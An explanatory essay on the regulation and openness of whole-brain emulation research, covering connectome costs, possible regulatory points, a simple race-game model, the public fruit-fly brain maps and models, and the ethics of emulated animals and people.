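# Regulating whole-brain emulation, and whether advanced research should be open

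## What a brain emulation is, and what could be regulated or kept open

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which software would reproduce the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The usual reference point is a technical roadmap that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at the University of Oxford, published in 2008. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, but people already disagree about how governments should treat the research. Some would restrict or stop it, while others would press ahead and publish everything. There is a very similar disagreement about AI. Several laboratories or countries might also compete to be first, so part of the argument concerns incentives and draws on game theory.

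### Emulation and the things that resemble it

Much of the confusion in this area comes from the word "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, implemented at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

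Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. Neurons and their connections may be sufficient, or a faithful copy may also need hormones, non-neuronal cells called glia, or signalling chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a strictly empirical question, but they do require a model to include at least 90% of the brain's neurons to count as "whole". They also define a "minimal brain emulation", the baseline a model must meet to count as an emulation at all. A model could meet that baseline and still predict the real brain badly.

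Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there isn't one. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

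General-purpose language models are not brain emulations, but Maximilian Schons, who led the report, has given conflicting answers about whether they are brain simulators. In his essay for Asimov Press, *Building Brains on a Computer*, he says they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. In a May 2026 interview with the Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, he said that "in a sense" they are. The second answer seems right by the report's own definitions, since a simulation only has to match some human outputs.

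A "digital twin" is different again, though people use the term loosely. In the strict sense, used in University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, it is a model built from one person's brain data and updated with new measurements. Such a model can still be quite coarse. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes personal models of 6,986 people, each with 90 connected brain regions, which researchers tuned until the simulated scan resembled the real one. These models represent statistical patterns of brain activity and contain no memories or thoughts. A law about "digital copies of brains" would probably apply to them long before it applied to anything resembling a mind.

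### Three steps, and what each leaves behind

Emulating a brain takes three kinds of work: recording its activity, mapping its structure, and building and running a model from the results. A programme can stop after any of them and still have produced something.

Recording neural activity requires a living brain. Electrodes can time individual spikes to the millisecond, but they typically record only a few hundred to a few thousand cells. Microscopes and fluorescent indicators can record up to about a million cells of mouse cortex, but too slowly to detect single spikes in many types of neuron. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the closest attempts at about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half of the 302 neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. If the work stops after recording, the data can still be used to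 train predictive models and to test any emulation that anyone builds later.

A brain can be mapped at the resolution emulation requires only after death. Researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image them under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm and the fruit fly. For the mouse, the largest dense reconstruction is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of about the same size, researchers have fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons. A connectome usually contains little information about the molecules that set the strength of a connection, and inferring what a circuit does from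 its structure alone is still an unsolved problem.

In the last step, modellers turn the map into equations and fit the unknown quantities to the recordings. They then attach the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Any difference means the model is missing something and shows what to measure next.

Researchers can also jump to this step with hardly any of the data. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on about 14,000 GPUs, the processors that also train AI models. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took around ten hours. As Schons explains in the Asimov Press essay, the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers' own brains, at a resolution a million times coarser than a cell, and cut the synapses per neuron to an average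 of 600, five to ten times too few. The simulation is a feat of computing, but it is far from an emulation of the man who was scanned. Much the same is true of a simulation of mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it and also co-authored the 2025 report, told GEN's *Brain simulation* that it shows that much larger models are achievable with enough computing power, which seems fair as a claim about computing.

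Here, "partial brain emulation" means anything that captures some of what makes a brain capable without reproducing the whole brain. This includes a good deal of ordinary neuroscience.

### A digital twin that is not an emulation

The Stanford Digital Brain Project, which the university's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced on 2 November 2026, will record and model the brain without mapping its wiring. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or some 140 hours per person, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). It will use the data to train a foundation model, a large neural network that other researchers can adapt to many tasks. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project; Stanford declined to disclose the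 amount. Chan (2026) reported in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* that, nine days after the announcement, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit participants.

Participants will go through two scanners that don't require surgery. One, a 7-tesla functional MRI machine, locates activity to about a millimetre but follows it slowly. The other, a helmet of magnetic sensors, tracks activity to the millisecond but locates it less precisely. Neither can resolve a single neuron, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues give such methods little attention. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), a model that has to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, may reach a finer resolution than either scanner, rivalling that of invasive recording. The team has not yet collected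 the data that would test this.

If it works, the result would be a model trained on data from many people to predict responses, not based on a measured wiring diagram. It wouldn't be an emulation, and on Warwick's strict definition it wouldn't quite be a digital twin either, unless the team also fitted versions to individuals and kept them up to date.

Neuroscientists also disagree about how much such a model would explain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covers an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether a model that predicts brain activity helps anyone understand the brain, and whether understanding requires modelling the body too. This may matter less to regulators than to scientists. One of the project's aims is to find where to intervene in a diseased brain to push it towards a healthy state. A model that could do that would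 be useful, and open to abuse, even if nobody understood why it worked.

### Where the field stands, and what it would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with neighbouring specialities included. The central finding of the report's short companion, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), is that a shortage of good experimental data holds the field back more than any shortage of hardware or algorithms. Datasets that combine structure and function from the same individual are especially rare. The University of Warwick review, which approaches the subject through digital twins, similarly concludes that fidelity depends more on how much of a living brain researchers can measure than on how many cells a computer can hold.

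Below a million neurons, the range of fruit flies, bees and small fish, the shortage looks temporary. The companion document estimates that an emulation project at that scale would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could produce results within the decade. The Allen Institute estimates three to eight years for the zebrafish and the fruit fly, and probably a few decades for a human. It seems reasonable to discount these forecasts somewhat, because they come from people close to the work and the companion document ends with a list of projects for funders. Physical limits will probably prevent anyone from recording from every cell in a mammalian brain, so modellers would have to infer much of its function from its structure, which they can't yet do.

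Two documents from the same project differ by a factor of ten on the cost of a mouse connectome. The companion document estimates $1 billion, while Schons's essay estimates $100 million and about five years. The companion document also estimates $100 billion for a human connectome. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and a human about 86 billion, so the companion document's estimates come to about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.20 for the human. Schons's estimate comes to about $1.40 per neuron for the mouse.

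| Figure | Total | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023: mouse connectome, imaging and proofreading | $7.2–21.3 billion | $100–300 |
| *State of Brain Emulation 2025*: mouse threshold | $1 billion | about $14 |
| Schons for Asimov Press: mouse connectome | $100 million | about $1.40 |
| *State of Brain Emulation 2025*: human threshold | $100 billion | about $1.20 |

The $1 billion and $100 billion figures are budget thresholds on a chart of the cost per neuron, which falls from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. Each threshold most likely marks the cost per neuron at which a budget of that size would buy a complete map. If so, the figures aren't estimates of what the map will cost, and Schons is assuming that the cost per neuron keeps falling after it passes the mouse threshold. Three techniques give him reason to assume this. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so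 that light microscopes can replace electron microscopes, protein barcodes give neurons distinct colours, and a Google tool called PATHFINDER automates much of the proofreading, which made up nearly all of Wellcome's bill.

The other half of the answer is that a map costs less than a working model. The companion document's list of projects by size puts a first mouse connectome at $100 million and up, which agrees with the essay, and a mouse emulation at $1 billion and up. Nobody has mapped a mouse brain at any of these prices. Recent larval zebrafish work cost roughly $100 per neuron, and at that rate a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion, near the bottom of Wellcome's range. The human figures are less consistent, because the same list has a human emulation effort starting at $10 billion, a tenth of the threshold for the connectome alone. The $10 billion must be either initial funding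 or a bet on prices closer to 12 cents per neuron.

### What can be open

"Open" means little until one adds what is open, and to whom. Open access here means free availability to anyone, and it can apply to quite different things:

- papers, which carry findings and arguments;
- data, such as recordings, brain images and finished connectomes;
- code for tracing neurons, fitting models and running them;
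- methods, from recipes for preparing tissue to the design of a microscope;
- trained models, meaning the fitted parameters themselves. In AI, an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

A laboratory can publish some of these and hold back the rest. The Stanford project has promised datasets, experimental protocols, models, code and benchmarks, but its datasets will come with "public or controlled access", and controlled access means that someone decides who can use them. The data, figures and code released with the 2025 report are more open, because their licence lets anyone reuse them with credit.

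The case for opening most items on the list is the same as in other sciences, because openness lets other people check the work and build on it. Trained models are different. If a human emulation ever worked, its parameters would amount to a copy of somebody, and an open-weight release would let anyone run that person.

### Where a regulator could act

Strict regulation means licensing, a moratorium or a ban, while milder regulation means reporting duties or voluntary codes. Either kind must apply to an activity that officials can observe, and the three steps include five possible ones.

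Scanning is the earliest stage that could be regulated. Wellcome's plan for the mouse called for 20 electron microscopes running in parallel for about five years, and an operation of that size would be easy to license and hard to hide. But the newer methods that Schons favours use light microscopes, which are far more common. Scanning living people already requires approval from an ethics board, which Stanford is waiting for. A ban on scanning would be powerful, but it would also hinder research on disease, which uses the same machines.

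The data could also be regulated. Images of a human brain at the resolution needed to trace neurons would fill more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes), which few organisations could store. A regulator could restrict who holds a human connectome or require controlled access, but this would only work before release, because the regulator couldn't control copies of a public dataset.

AI regulation already relies on controlling computing power, but this approach would work well only for the largest brain emulations. A human emulation might occupy an entire data centre, while a single GPU can already simulate an insect-sized nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse emulation would need one to two terabytes of memory, which would fit on four to seven leading GPUs with 288 gigabytes each. Their estimate assumes fairly simple neurons and leaves out the speed of the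 links between processors. A limit low enough to cover a mouse emulation would also cover a great deal of everyday AI work.

The remaining activities that could be regulated are running and copying emulations. A licence could specify how long an emulation may run, at what speed and for whose benefit. A separate rule could limit the number of copies, which would otherwise cost little more than the hardware they run on. If plenty of computing power already exists when the first emulation works, a situation known as a hardware overhang, many copies could run at once or at high speed, so a limit introduced a year later would come too late.

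### Why rivals matter: the Nash equilibrium

All of this assumes that developers respond to a rule as intended. When developers compete, each one's best choice depends on what the others do. The basic tool for analyzing such situations is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Two hypothetical laboratories, A and B, can each work carefully or fast. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

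| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A is fast** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Laboratory A does better to hurry whatever laboratory B does. If B is careful, A gets 8 for hurrying and 6 for being careful. If B hurries, A gets 3 for hurrying and 0 for being careful. B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to hurry, even if neither is reckless or mistaken. Each then gets 3, although each would get 6 if both were careful.

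A regulator could fine any laboratory that hurries. A fine of 1 changes nobody's choice and leaves both laboratories with 2 instead of 3. With a fine of 4, care becomes the better choice whatever the other does. With a fine of 2.5, a laboratory that expects its rival to be careful gets 6 by taking care and 5.5 by hurrying, so it takes care. If it expects its rival to hurry, it gets 0 by taking care and 0.5 by hurrying, so it hurries too. Both outcomes are equilibria, so a fine in this middle range works only if the laboratories trust each other to take care. Openness also affects these choices, because publishing changes what rivals know about each other and how much of a lead anyone has to protect.

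A race model is a more elaborate game of this type, in which developers choose between speed and safety and the first to finish gains most. Whether it describes real developers depends on the payoffs, some of which can be investigated. What did researchers do with the complete wiring of a fruit fly once anyone could download it? What protection would people who agree to a scan, and the resulting emulations, need? Who would gain and who would lose if employers could copy workers? Is it safer to emulate early and in public, or to leave the research alone? Do rivals take more risks when they can see each other's progress? When does a rule slow them down without making matters worse? How would openness affect the race that already exists in AI? How much of this do existing laws and funding rules settle?

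## The public wiring diagram of the fruit fly

By the autumn of 2026, people had used public maps of the fruit fly's nervous system to work out which neurons make a fly feed, to steer a virtual fly around a sandpit and to play *Doom*. Nobody has completely mapped a larger nervous system, and anyone can download the fly maps, so the fly is the best available evidence of how openness affects this field.

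FlyWire, a consortium led from Princeton University, published the first complete map of an adult fly's brain in October 2024. It covers 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, all from one female. Openness helped produce the map. As Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues explain in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, FlyWire reused other groups' microscope images and their predictions of where the synapses are and which neurotransmitter (the chemical that carries a signal across a synapse) each neuron releases.

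### From a graph to a network that fires

A connectome is a static map of the connections between neurons, with no rule for when a neuron fires. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne et al., 2024) adds one of the simplest rules neuroscientists use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Each model neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Input raises or lowers the voltage, which leaks back towards rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and it cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

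Two equations describe this, where v is the neuron's voltage, V its resting voltage and g the input still acting on it:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5, so input fades faster than the voltage can respond to it. For each synapse between an upstream neuron and this one, g rises by 0.275 millivolts if the upstream neuron is excitatory, or falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory, 1.8 milliseconds after the upstream neuron fires. An excitatory connection of 40 synapses therefore adds 11 millivolts to g, but the voltage rises by less than 2 before the input fades. According to the equations, it takes simultaneous spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses to make a neuron at rest fire.

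Every neuron in the model obeys the same equations with the same constants, so neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit others. The team took all the constants from earlier work on flies except the 0.275 millivolts. They chose that value so that firing the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, at about 80% of its maximum. They therefore tuned the model's one free number on the feeding circuit, which also supplied most of their tests. The exact value doesn't seem to matter much, since the model stayed at least 85% accurate when they raised or lowered it by 30%.

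Whether each neuron excites or inhibits others matters more. Shiu and colleagues treated each neuron as wholly excitatory or wholly inhibitory, depending on its predicted neurotransmitter, and counted glutamate as inhibitory. When they made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. The model therefore needed at least this information about neurotransmitters as well as the wiring, though people often describe the work as showing what wiring alone can do.

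The model has 127,400 neurons, a little over 90% of FlyWire's final count. That is just above the threshold that Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, set for calling a brain model "whole".

### What the accuracy figure measures

To test the model, the team fired chosen neurons in software and noted which others responded. They then compared the results with data from living flies, some from earlier studies and some from new experiments in which they switched neurons on or off with light and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. Of 164 predictions they could check, 91% agreed with the experiments.

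That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. Most of the predictions came from a single screen of 106 cell types. The model predicted that 11 types would drive MN9, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 that it predicted would do nothing, 4 made the fly lift its proboscis. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably the source of the "95 percent accuracy" that Futurism later reported for its predictions of motor behaviour. But most neurons have no effect on the proboscis, and a model that predicted "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that had an effect, with one false positive. Shiu and colleagues also report 84% accuracy when the screen is excluded.

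The predictions are also narrow. They cover two circuits, one for feeding and one for grooming the antennae, and most are yes-or-no predictions about whether a neuron responds or matters. The team think the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Even the strongest sugar stimulus activates only 455 neurons, so more than 99% of the model stays silent in that test, and errors there could go unnoticed.

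Within those limits the evidence is good. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when the team shuffled the connection strengths at random. The model also predicted a previously unknown effect, that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppresses feeding. These neurons had seemed to attract flies to weak salt. In real flies, switching them on with light reduced the response to dilute sugar without abolishing the response to concentrated sugar, both as the model had predicted.

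The model's failures are just as useful, because they show what the map leaves out. Model neurons never fire without input, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. This may be why the model missed a cell type called Phantom, which probably promotes feeding by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model also found no role in feeding for a type called Usnea, though it matters a great deal in real flies. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that don't appear in a wiring diagram. When they knocked down a gene needed to process neuropeptides in just the Usnea neurons, the flies behaved as if those neurons had been switched off.

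The equations also keep the strength of every connection fixed, so the model can't learn. It doesn't simulate hunger or keep any memory of the previous second.

But anyone with a laptop can run the model, because simulating one second takes about five minutes on a single processor thread. Other researchers have already used it to identify neurons that regulate walking.

### Eon's embodied fly

Shiu is now head of engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup that hopes to emulate a mouse brain and eventually a human one. In March 2026 the company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats, with its simulated neurons shown flickering beside it. He called it the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce multiple behaviours. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, went further and wrote "We've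 uploaded a fruit fly".

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more careful. It describes an assembly of parts that other people had mostly already published:

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | The 2024 model, with FlyWire's wiring |
| Vision | A published model of the fly's visual system, which hardly affects behaviour here |
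| Body | NeuroMechFly, a physics simulation with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly |
| Leg movements | Controllers already trained to imitate real flies |
| Links between brain and body | Eon, which set them by hand |

The parts run in a loop. Sugar or "dust" in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Eon then reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body (a real fly has more than 1,000), and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster". The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes its sensory input for the next cycle.

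A LessWrong essay, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, argues that the simulated body produces most of what impresses viewers. NeuroMechFly's controllers can already make it walk and groom. In a living fly, these movements are controlled by about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon's fly has none of them. A short script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would produce a very similar video. The essay is right about the video, and Eon's own account of the controllers supports it. Its argument doesn't count against the 2024 model, because the evidence for that model came from experiments on flies.

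Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulation of the roundworm's 302-neuron nervous system to a virtual fly body, then trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two until the fly walked. Her preprint appeared about two weeks after Eon's announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a simulated worm nervous system can make a fly's body walk, realistic walking is poor evidence that the brain model is right. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, added that almost any random network connected to the body in this way might make it walk.

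The two systems may not be directly comparable. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to connect its parts, whereas Eon Systems describes ready-made controllers and hand-set links. Either way, the obvious check is to swap in a scrambled connectome and see whether the fly behaves worse. Shiu and his co-authors did this for the feeding circuit in 2024, but Eon's account of the embodied fly doesn't include such a test.

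Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes research on brain emulation, wants an even stricter test, one that compares a model's internal activity with known patterns in real brains. It argues that outputs alone can't establish how far a model is an emulation, and this follows from the definition of the term.

Andregg answers that uploading comes in degrees. The LessWrong essay replies that any model that uses anatomical wiring would then be a partial upload, including the 2024 model before Eon worked on it. Shiu has largely conceded the point. He told The Transmitter that the system is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. "Embodied model" seems the better choice, because a strict digital twin needs updating and FlyWire's fly died before anyone imaged her brain.

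Critics could analyse Eon's demonstration in detail within days because its main components were public. But the company hadn't published the specifics of how it joined them, so Turaga couldn't tell whether the result was any better than a random network. Outsiders can attempt the same thing without knowing anything Eon kept secret. A hobby project called *fly*, for example, connects the same wiring to the same simulated body, without training, to see whether anything resembling behaviour emerges.

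### The male fly, and a few video games

FlyWire's map covers only the brain. Andregg said in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that Eon couldn't trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. A second public map, from Janelia, the University of Cambridge, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology and Google Research, fills part of that gap by covering the brain and ventral nerve cord of a male fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Cell*, 3 September 2026) describes this map.

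The data came out well before the paper. According to Janelia's *Release notes*, the first version appeared in October 2025 and version 1.0 in June 2026. Both are under a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the material as long as they credit the source. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives a count of 166,700 neurons, while Reiser Lab's *Male CNS* (2026), a catalogue of the first version, lists 162,944. Even for a "complete" connectome, the count depends on the version used and which objects are counted as neurons.

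Google announced the map on the day the paper came out. Three days later the developer Alex Wormuth showed it playing *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and Wormuth's software turns the resulting activity into key presses. The next day Jessica Paquette posted a version that plays *Super Mario 64*, in which Mario jumps around and repeatedly walks into walls. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI's GPT Astra wrote all the code. Other programmers soon connected the fly to *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber*.

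These are toys, and the objection to Eon's video applies even more strongly to them. A fly has no neurons for pressing keys, so the programmer decides which neural activity counts as a key press. Wormuth's project also stimulates two dopamine cells whenever the player takes damage. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes this as a biological learning loop. Dopamine helps real flies learn, but the connectome contains no rule for how dopamine changes connections. Unless Wormuth wrote such a rule, the network doesn't learn from the extra spikes.

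The toys show how little it now takes to reuse a brain map. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) cites figures for one *Minecraft* version from the project's repository. That version contains 176,422 neurons, more than the official count, but omits any connection with fewer than five synapses. This leaves about 90 million synapses, compared with roughly 170 million in Reiser Lab's catalogue. The compressed file is small enough to include in the game add-on, so players never need to contact Janelia.

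### Expensive to measure, free to copy

The male fly paper has more than a hundred authors. If the map cost about as much per neuron as recent zebrafish work, roughly $100, the total would have been around $17 million. Janelia's *Download the dataset* lists the file sizes, and most of the files would fit on a cheap memory stick.

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| Microscope images, uncompressed | about 990,000 GB |
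| Position of every synapse | 12.7 GB |
| Full graph of connections | 1.1 GB |
| Compressed wiring in the *Minecraft* add-on | about 0.02 GB |

The size of the images is one byte for each point in the published volume. The graph is about 900,000 times smaller and is the part people need for a model like Shiu's.

This weakens one possible control on human data, which relied on few organisations being able to store two zettabytes of brain images. If the fly's ratio of images to graph held, the human wiring graph would take up only about two petabytes, which fits in a single server rack. Even if the graph were ten times larger, many companies and universities could store it, so a rule that relied on the difficulty of storage would protect only the images.

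No one can take back a release. A CC-BY licence is irrevocable for people who respect its terms, but the bigger obstacle is practical, because closing Janelia's servers would not affect the copies on other people's computers or inside game add-ons.

Mistakes persist in the same way. FlyWire's source images had been in use for years before researchers discovered that the whole dataset had left and right swapped. Shiu and his colleagues corrected for this in their paper, so the neurons it places on the left are ones that earlier papers had placed on the right. The error was harmless, and openness probably helped people find it, but nobody could correct every copy already in circulation.

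For the fly, releasing the maps seems to have done more good than harm. They leave out most of the chemistry and all of the learning rules, so they fall far short of a working animal. Outsiders have used them to make discoveries and to correct an exaggerated claim, and the worst misuse so far is a video-game Mario that fails to find the door. But if someone later learns to infer the missing chemistry from the images, every copy already downloaded will reveal more.

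That would matter much more for a person. Neither fly could have given or refused permission, and neither had a medical history or private memories for the data to expose. A human connectome might one day reveal illnesses, habits or memories that no current method can read. The donor would have to agree to uses that nobody can yet describe, and because mapping at this resolution happens after death, they couldn't change their mind once those uses became possible. If the donor had named someone to decide for them, that person could refuse new requests under controlled access, but couldn't stop people from using a file that was already public.

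## Rules to protect emulated minds and the people scanned

An emulation cannot be asked beforehand whether it wants to exist, even if the donor agrees to the brain scan. If the emulation turned out to have a mind, it would need protection separate from the donor's. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, credits Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, with pioneering the ethics of brain emulation. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) asked how moral concerns should shape policy for the field and mostly proposed precautions that researchers could take while continuing their work.

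### The principle of analogy

Sandberg urges caution because an emulation can feel pain if pain depends on the internal causes that the emulation reproduces. The argument assumes that the mind is physical, that mental states depend on what the parts of a brain do rather than what they are made of, and that a computer can reproduce the relevant activity. Sandberg doesn't claim to know that all this is true. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, he describes emulation as a programme for testing such assumptions.

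He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that he doubts people will ever agree on whether software can suffer. He therefore proposes a "principle of analogy", which is to assume that an emulated animal has the same capacity for experience as the real one and treat it accordingly. If pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. Researchers might give the emulated mouse virtual painkillers or leave the pain system out of the model. In a 2013 talk covered by Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he also called for giving virtual animals a high quality of life, which might mean making a dull virtual environment more interesting.

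Preventing pain in an emulation should cost little compared with building it, but can defeat the emulation's purpose. A laboratory testing painkillers on emulated mice needs mice that can feel pain, and a model without a pain system is a less faithful copy. Ethics committees already weigh such experiments on real mice and could apply the same test to emulated ones.

A regulator who adopts the principle doesn't need a theory of consciousness and can apply the existing rules for real animals. But those rules have gaps, which would carry over to emulations. EU law on animal research protects live vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research. If emulations were treated strictly like the animals they copy, a future fly emulation developed from today's models would get no protection under the EU law, and an emulated laboratory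 mouse would get none under the American act (though separate rules for federally funded research do cover real mice).

Governments might also welcome emulated animals as a way to reduce suffering. POST's *Technology alternatives to animals in life sciences research* (2026), a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, covers a 2025 strategy for replacing animals in science. Emulated mice might replace real ones in experiments, but if Sandberg is right, an ethics committee would need to review those experiments too. Researchers would also have to experiment on real animals to make the emulation accurate.

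### When the emulation is a person

Emulating a person raises a problem before the emulation runs, because scanning will most likely destroy the brain. Sandberg compares scanning a living volunteer to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Scanning donors only after they have died of other causes avoids this, but they then can't inspect the result or object to it.

The first human emulations may also have brain damage, because early scans will probably be flawed. Sandberg thinks we would have a duty to look after them, and that researchers may not shut down an emulation if doctors may not withdraw life support from a person in the same condition. MercatorNet quotes his warning that this could leave a large number of emulation "patients". Engineers usually learn by trial and error, but each damaged emulation could need hardware and electricity indefinitely. A regulator could make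 laboratories set aside money for lifetime care before their first attempt, much as nuclear operators pay in advance for decommissioning.

A laboratory could save a damaged emulation's state and restart it once somebody knows how to repair it, but Sandberg leaves open whether this would be acceptable. The emulation may not notice a temporary pause, but if nobody ever restarts it, it is hard to say how the pause differs from death. Sandberg has also raised the idea of "time-rate rights", under which an emulation could insist on running in real time so that it can keep up with the people it knows.

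Deletion is less final for an emulation than death is for a person, provided a backup exists. An emulation that is destroyed and restored from yesterday's backup loses a day, which Sandberg calls a partial death. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that deleting one of several copies is at worst like property damage, while destroying something unique and as complex as a person could be an especially heinous crime. He conjectures that a living brain can't be backed up, which would explain why killing a person is different. On this account, lawmakers could protect emulations without first deciding whether they are conscious.

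This seems too permissive as a rule for running emulations. Two copies diverge as soon as they have different experiences, so a copy that has run for a year since its last backup has a year of memories that exist nowhere else. The rule would also let an owner torment a copy and then restore the backup. Sandberg asks whether an emulation could volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if a backup would be restored afterward. Present standards for self-experimentation forbid this, and they should be kept because the copy in the experiment suffers just as much whether or not a backup replaces it.

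Duplicates would cause problems in nearly every branch of law. If a married person made a copy of themselves, would both be married, and would the original's contracts bind both? Could a court punish the copy for a crime the original committed before the copying? If copies were easy to make, there could be enough of them to decide an election. Sandberg also wonders whether each copy should start with an equal share of the original's property. A rule of one active copy per person would postpone most of these questions, since they arise only when two copies are active at once. But the rule would not prevent illicit copying, which Sandberg expects could go undetected. If a court did find an illicit copy, it would have to decide what the copy was owed, since the copy would remember the same life as the licensed one and would have done nothing wrong.

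### Metzinger's moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks precautions like Sandberg's come too late. In an argument from 2003 that Gizmodo quotes, he compares building the first conscious machines to engineering infants with cognitive disabilities in order to study them. He argues that early systems would have all kinds of defects and would experience those defects, and that no one on an ethics committee would represent the systems. In 2021 he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it.

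Metzinger and Sandberg both think software might suffer and that researchers might fail to notice, but they disagree about how to find out whether it does. Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone won't settle the matter and that "we have to build these systems", ideally a human emulation, so that people could ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. Metzinger's moratorium would ban that experiment.

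Building an emulation might not settle much about consciousness anyway. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, one respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, still express enthusiasm. Likewise, nearly everybody says they are conscious, so an accurate copy will say so too, whether or not it is. That answer would add little to what Sandberg already assumes. If an otherwise accurate copy said that it felt nothing, that would be more informative, because it would be surprising evidence against consciousness.

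A moratorium has a different weakness, because someone must decide what "knowingly risks" covers. The phrase could be read to stop only human emulation, or broadly enough to stop work on insects. If human emulation is still a few decades away, as the Allen Institute expects, a ban until 2050 might hardly delay it, while stopping most of the animal work that would show people how to do it. Metzinger may well want that, but the moratorium would then mostly affect work on fish and mice, where the evidence about suffering is hardest to interpret.

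### What tests of fidelity can settle

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) doubts that copying a brain's wiring would copy the mind at all. The empirical and philosophical parts of his argument have very different consequences for a regulator.

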